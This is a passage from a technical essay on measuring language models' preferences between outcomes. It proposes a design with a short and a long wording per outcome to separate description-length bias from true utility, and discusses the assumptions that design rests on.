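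The second remedy uses anchors, a few trusted labels that give the correct verdict for some pairs. The analyst applies the length correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With five anchors, this rule wrongly applied the correction in 2 of 6,000 trials, and with ten or more it never did. The trials reused only 60 pools, so the data are still compatible with a true error rate of up to 6% of pools. The rule is also cautious, applying the correction in only 59% of trials on pools where length was irrelevant to quality, even with 40 anchors. It tests whether a given correction helps but, unlike the two-form design, does not estimate c.

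### Preferences have no answer key

An anchor for a preference would be a pair of options for which we already know which one the language model prefers. Such pairs are scarce because, as Buchanan and Foster explain, "no choice is correct in the abstract" when economic ends conflict. Human labels don't provide anchors because they record people's preferences rather than the model's. The model's behaviour might, but Zhou and Ackerman found that fitted utilities had almost no effect on how well models worked, so we can't yet use effort to determine which utilities are right.

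A researcher can bound the effect of description length in the few choices where one option clearly dominates the other. For example, almost any preference over money favours $110 over $100, so the researcher can describe the $100 at length and the $110 briefly. If the model takes the $100, the extra words have outweighed ten dollars. If it always takes the $110, we learn only that their effect is smaller than that. A researcher could also estimate the length effect c on questions of fact, such as which of two cities has more people, and apply that estimate to preference questions. This assumes that a long description sways a model equally in both kinds of question, which nobody has shown.

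The problem extends beyond length. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the result of a reward function and a planner, which is whatever turns rewards into actions, including any biases. They prove that any reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. For instance, an agent that maximises a reward acts exactly like one that minimises the negative of that reward. They also argue that preferring simpler explanations doesn't help, because some absurd pairs of planner and reward are among the simplest. We therefore have to assume something about which behaviour counts as a mistake. Random utility models already include one such assumption, that a higher utility makes a choice more likely. Separating length from preference requires one more assumption of this kind.

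### A design with two wordings per outcome

The two-form remedy can still be adapted to outcomes. Chawla and colleagues vary the wording of the question, which applies to both options at once. This design varies the description of each outcome separately:

1. Write a short and a long description of every outcome. The long version of "You receive a kayak" might be "You receive a kayak, which is a narrow boat that you move with a double-bladed paddle". The extra words define the kayak, because a colour or a brand would change the gift.
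2. For each selected pair, draw one of the four combinations of short and long at random.
3. Ask the question in both orders, with ten answers in each, and record the order and both wordings with every answer.
4. Fit one utility per outcome, not one per description, with L equal to 0 for short and 1 for long:

log( P(first chosen) / P(second chosen) ) = U(first) − U(second) + c · (L(first) − L(second)) + κ

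This takes no more prompts than Mazeika and colleagues' procedure. With 500 outcomes, the model has 502 parameters and 501 independent columns, so only the zero point is arbitrary. If each of the 1,000 descriptions had its own utility, there would be 1,002 parameters and 1,000 independent columns, and we again could not determine c.

Xu and colleagues also compare the two forms of one answer with each other. A preference study should probably leave out these comparisons, because most models show an unusually strong position effect when the two options are the same, and comparisons between different outcomes are enough to determine c.

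To see how the estimates arise, suppose that x is better than y by 0.5, the long wording adds 0.8 and the first slot adds 1:

| Wording of x | Wording of y | x chosen when first | x chosen when second | Half the sum of the log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | 81.8% | 37.8% | 0.5 |
| Long | Short | 90.9% | 57.4% | 1.3 |
| Short | Long | 66.8% | 21.4% | −0.3 |
| Long | Long | 81.8% | 37.8% | 0.5 |

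The last column removes the position term. Lengthening x raises the value in that column by 0.8 and lengthening y lowers it by 0.8, which gives c. The rows with matching wordings give the utility gap. Anyone who tested only the short x against the long y would conclude that the model prefers y.

With 500 outcomes and the usual number of answers, the standard error of c would be roughly 0.01 if the answers are independent and the typical pair splits 90 to 10. The researcher can also fit a separate wording effect for each outcome to check whether one constant is adequate. Each outcome would have about 360 answers in each wording, so these effects would have standard errors of about 0.25, and the check would detect only large differences. If the effects differ, short and long descriptions may produce different rankings, and the choices can't show which ranking is the model's real preference.

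### What the design assumes

The design measures the effect of lengthening a description. To call that effect a bias, we have to assume that the outcome stayed the same. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, call this assumption frame separability. The 0.8 is part of the model's preference if the definition of a kayak makes the gift more attractive to a model that had only a vague idea of kayaks, but it is an artifact if the model simply favors long text. Both explanations predict the same rates in all eight cells of the table.

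Even a definition may carry information. *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames* argues that two descriptions are equivalent in the relevant sense only if nothing that bears on the decision can be inferred from the speaker's choice between them. A reader could reasonably suspect that whoever bothered to describe the paddle thinks the kayak is worth having. Stating in the prompt that a coin toss determined the length of each description would remove the grounds for that suspicion, though the model might not take this into account.

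Rewriting may also change more than length. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied this problem for reward models, which score answers during the training of language models. When a language model rewrote a text to change its sentiment, it often corrected typing errors too. *RATE* therefore rewrites the text a second time, back to the original sentiment, and compares the two rewrites, since both now have clean spelling. Applied to length, this method would lengthen each outcome, shorten the result, and compare those two versions, discarding the original. It works if the side effects are the same in both directions and add to the score independently of the intended change. The first condition is doubtful for length, since a rewriter may add details when lengthening a text and drop details when shortening it.

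The effect of rewording seems to depend on the task. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested ten paraphrases of each value-laden phrase in a set of clinical dilemmas, some with every word changed. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro departed from their usual decision about as often on the paraphrases as on repeats of the identical text, and far more often when the phrase had the opposite ethical meaning. This gives some support to the shared-utility assumption, but the paraphrases did not systematically make one option longer, and flip rates averaged over many cases can hide a shift in the close ones. By contrast, *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that rephrasing a political questionnaire changed the size, and sometimes the direction, of the differences between a model's answers in different languages.

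A researcher who doubts that the wording effect is pure bias can make the weaker assumption that each outcome's true utility lies between its short and long values. If x in its short form beats y in its long form, over both orders, then x is better wherever in those ranges the true values lie. In the table, x loses that comparison, so the pair stays undecided. If the true gap had been 1 instead of 0.5, x would have won by 0.2. This method gives a partial ranking that leaves close pairs unranked.

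This weaker assumption can fail too. If even the short description of an apartment is more appealing than it ought to be, both of the apartment's values are too high. Goldin and Reck give the same warning about people who make the same mistake under every frame. Some outcomes also have no neutral description. An asteroid strike, for example, is dramatic however briefly it is described. The researcher also cannot assume that a longer description is more attractive. The judges in the Moon study favoured elaborate clauses but penalised obvious filler, so the researcher can treat the long form as the upper end of the range only if it does better than the short one in the data.
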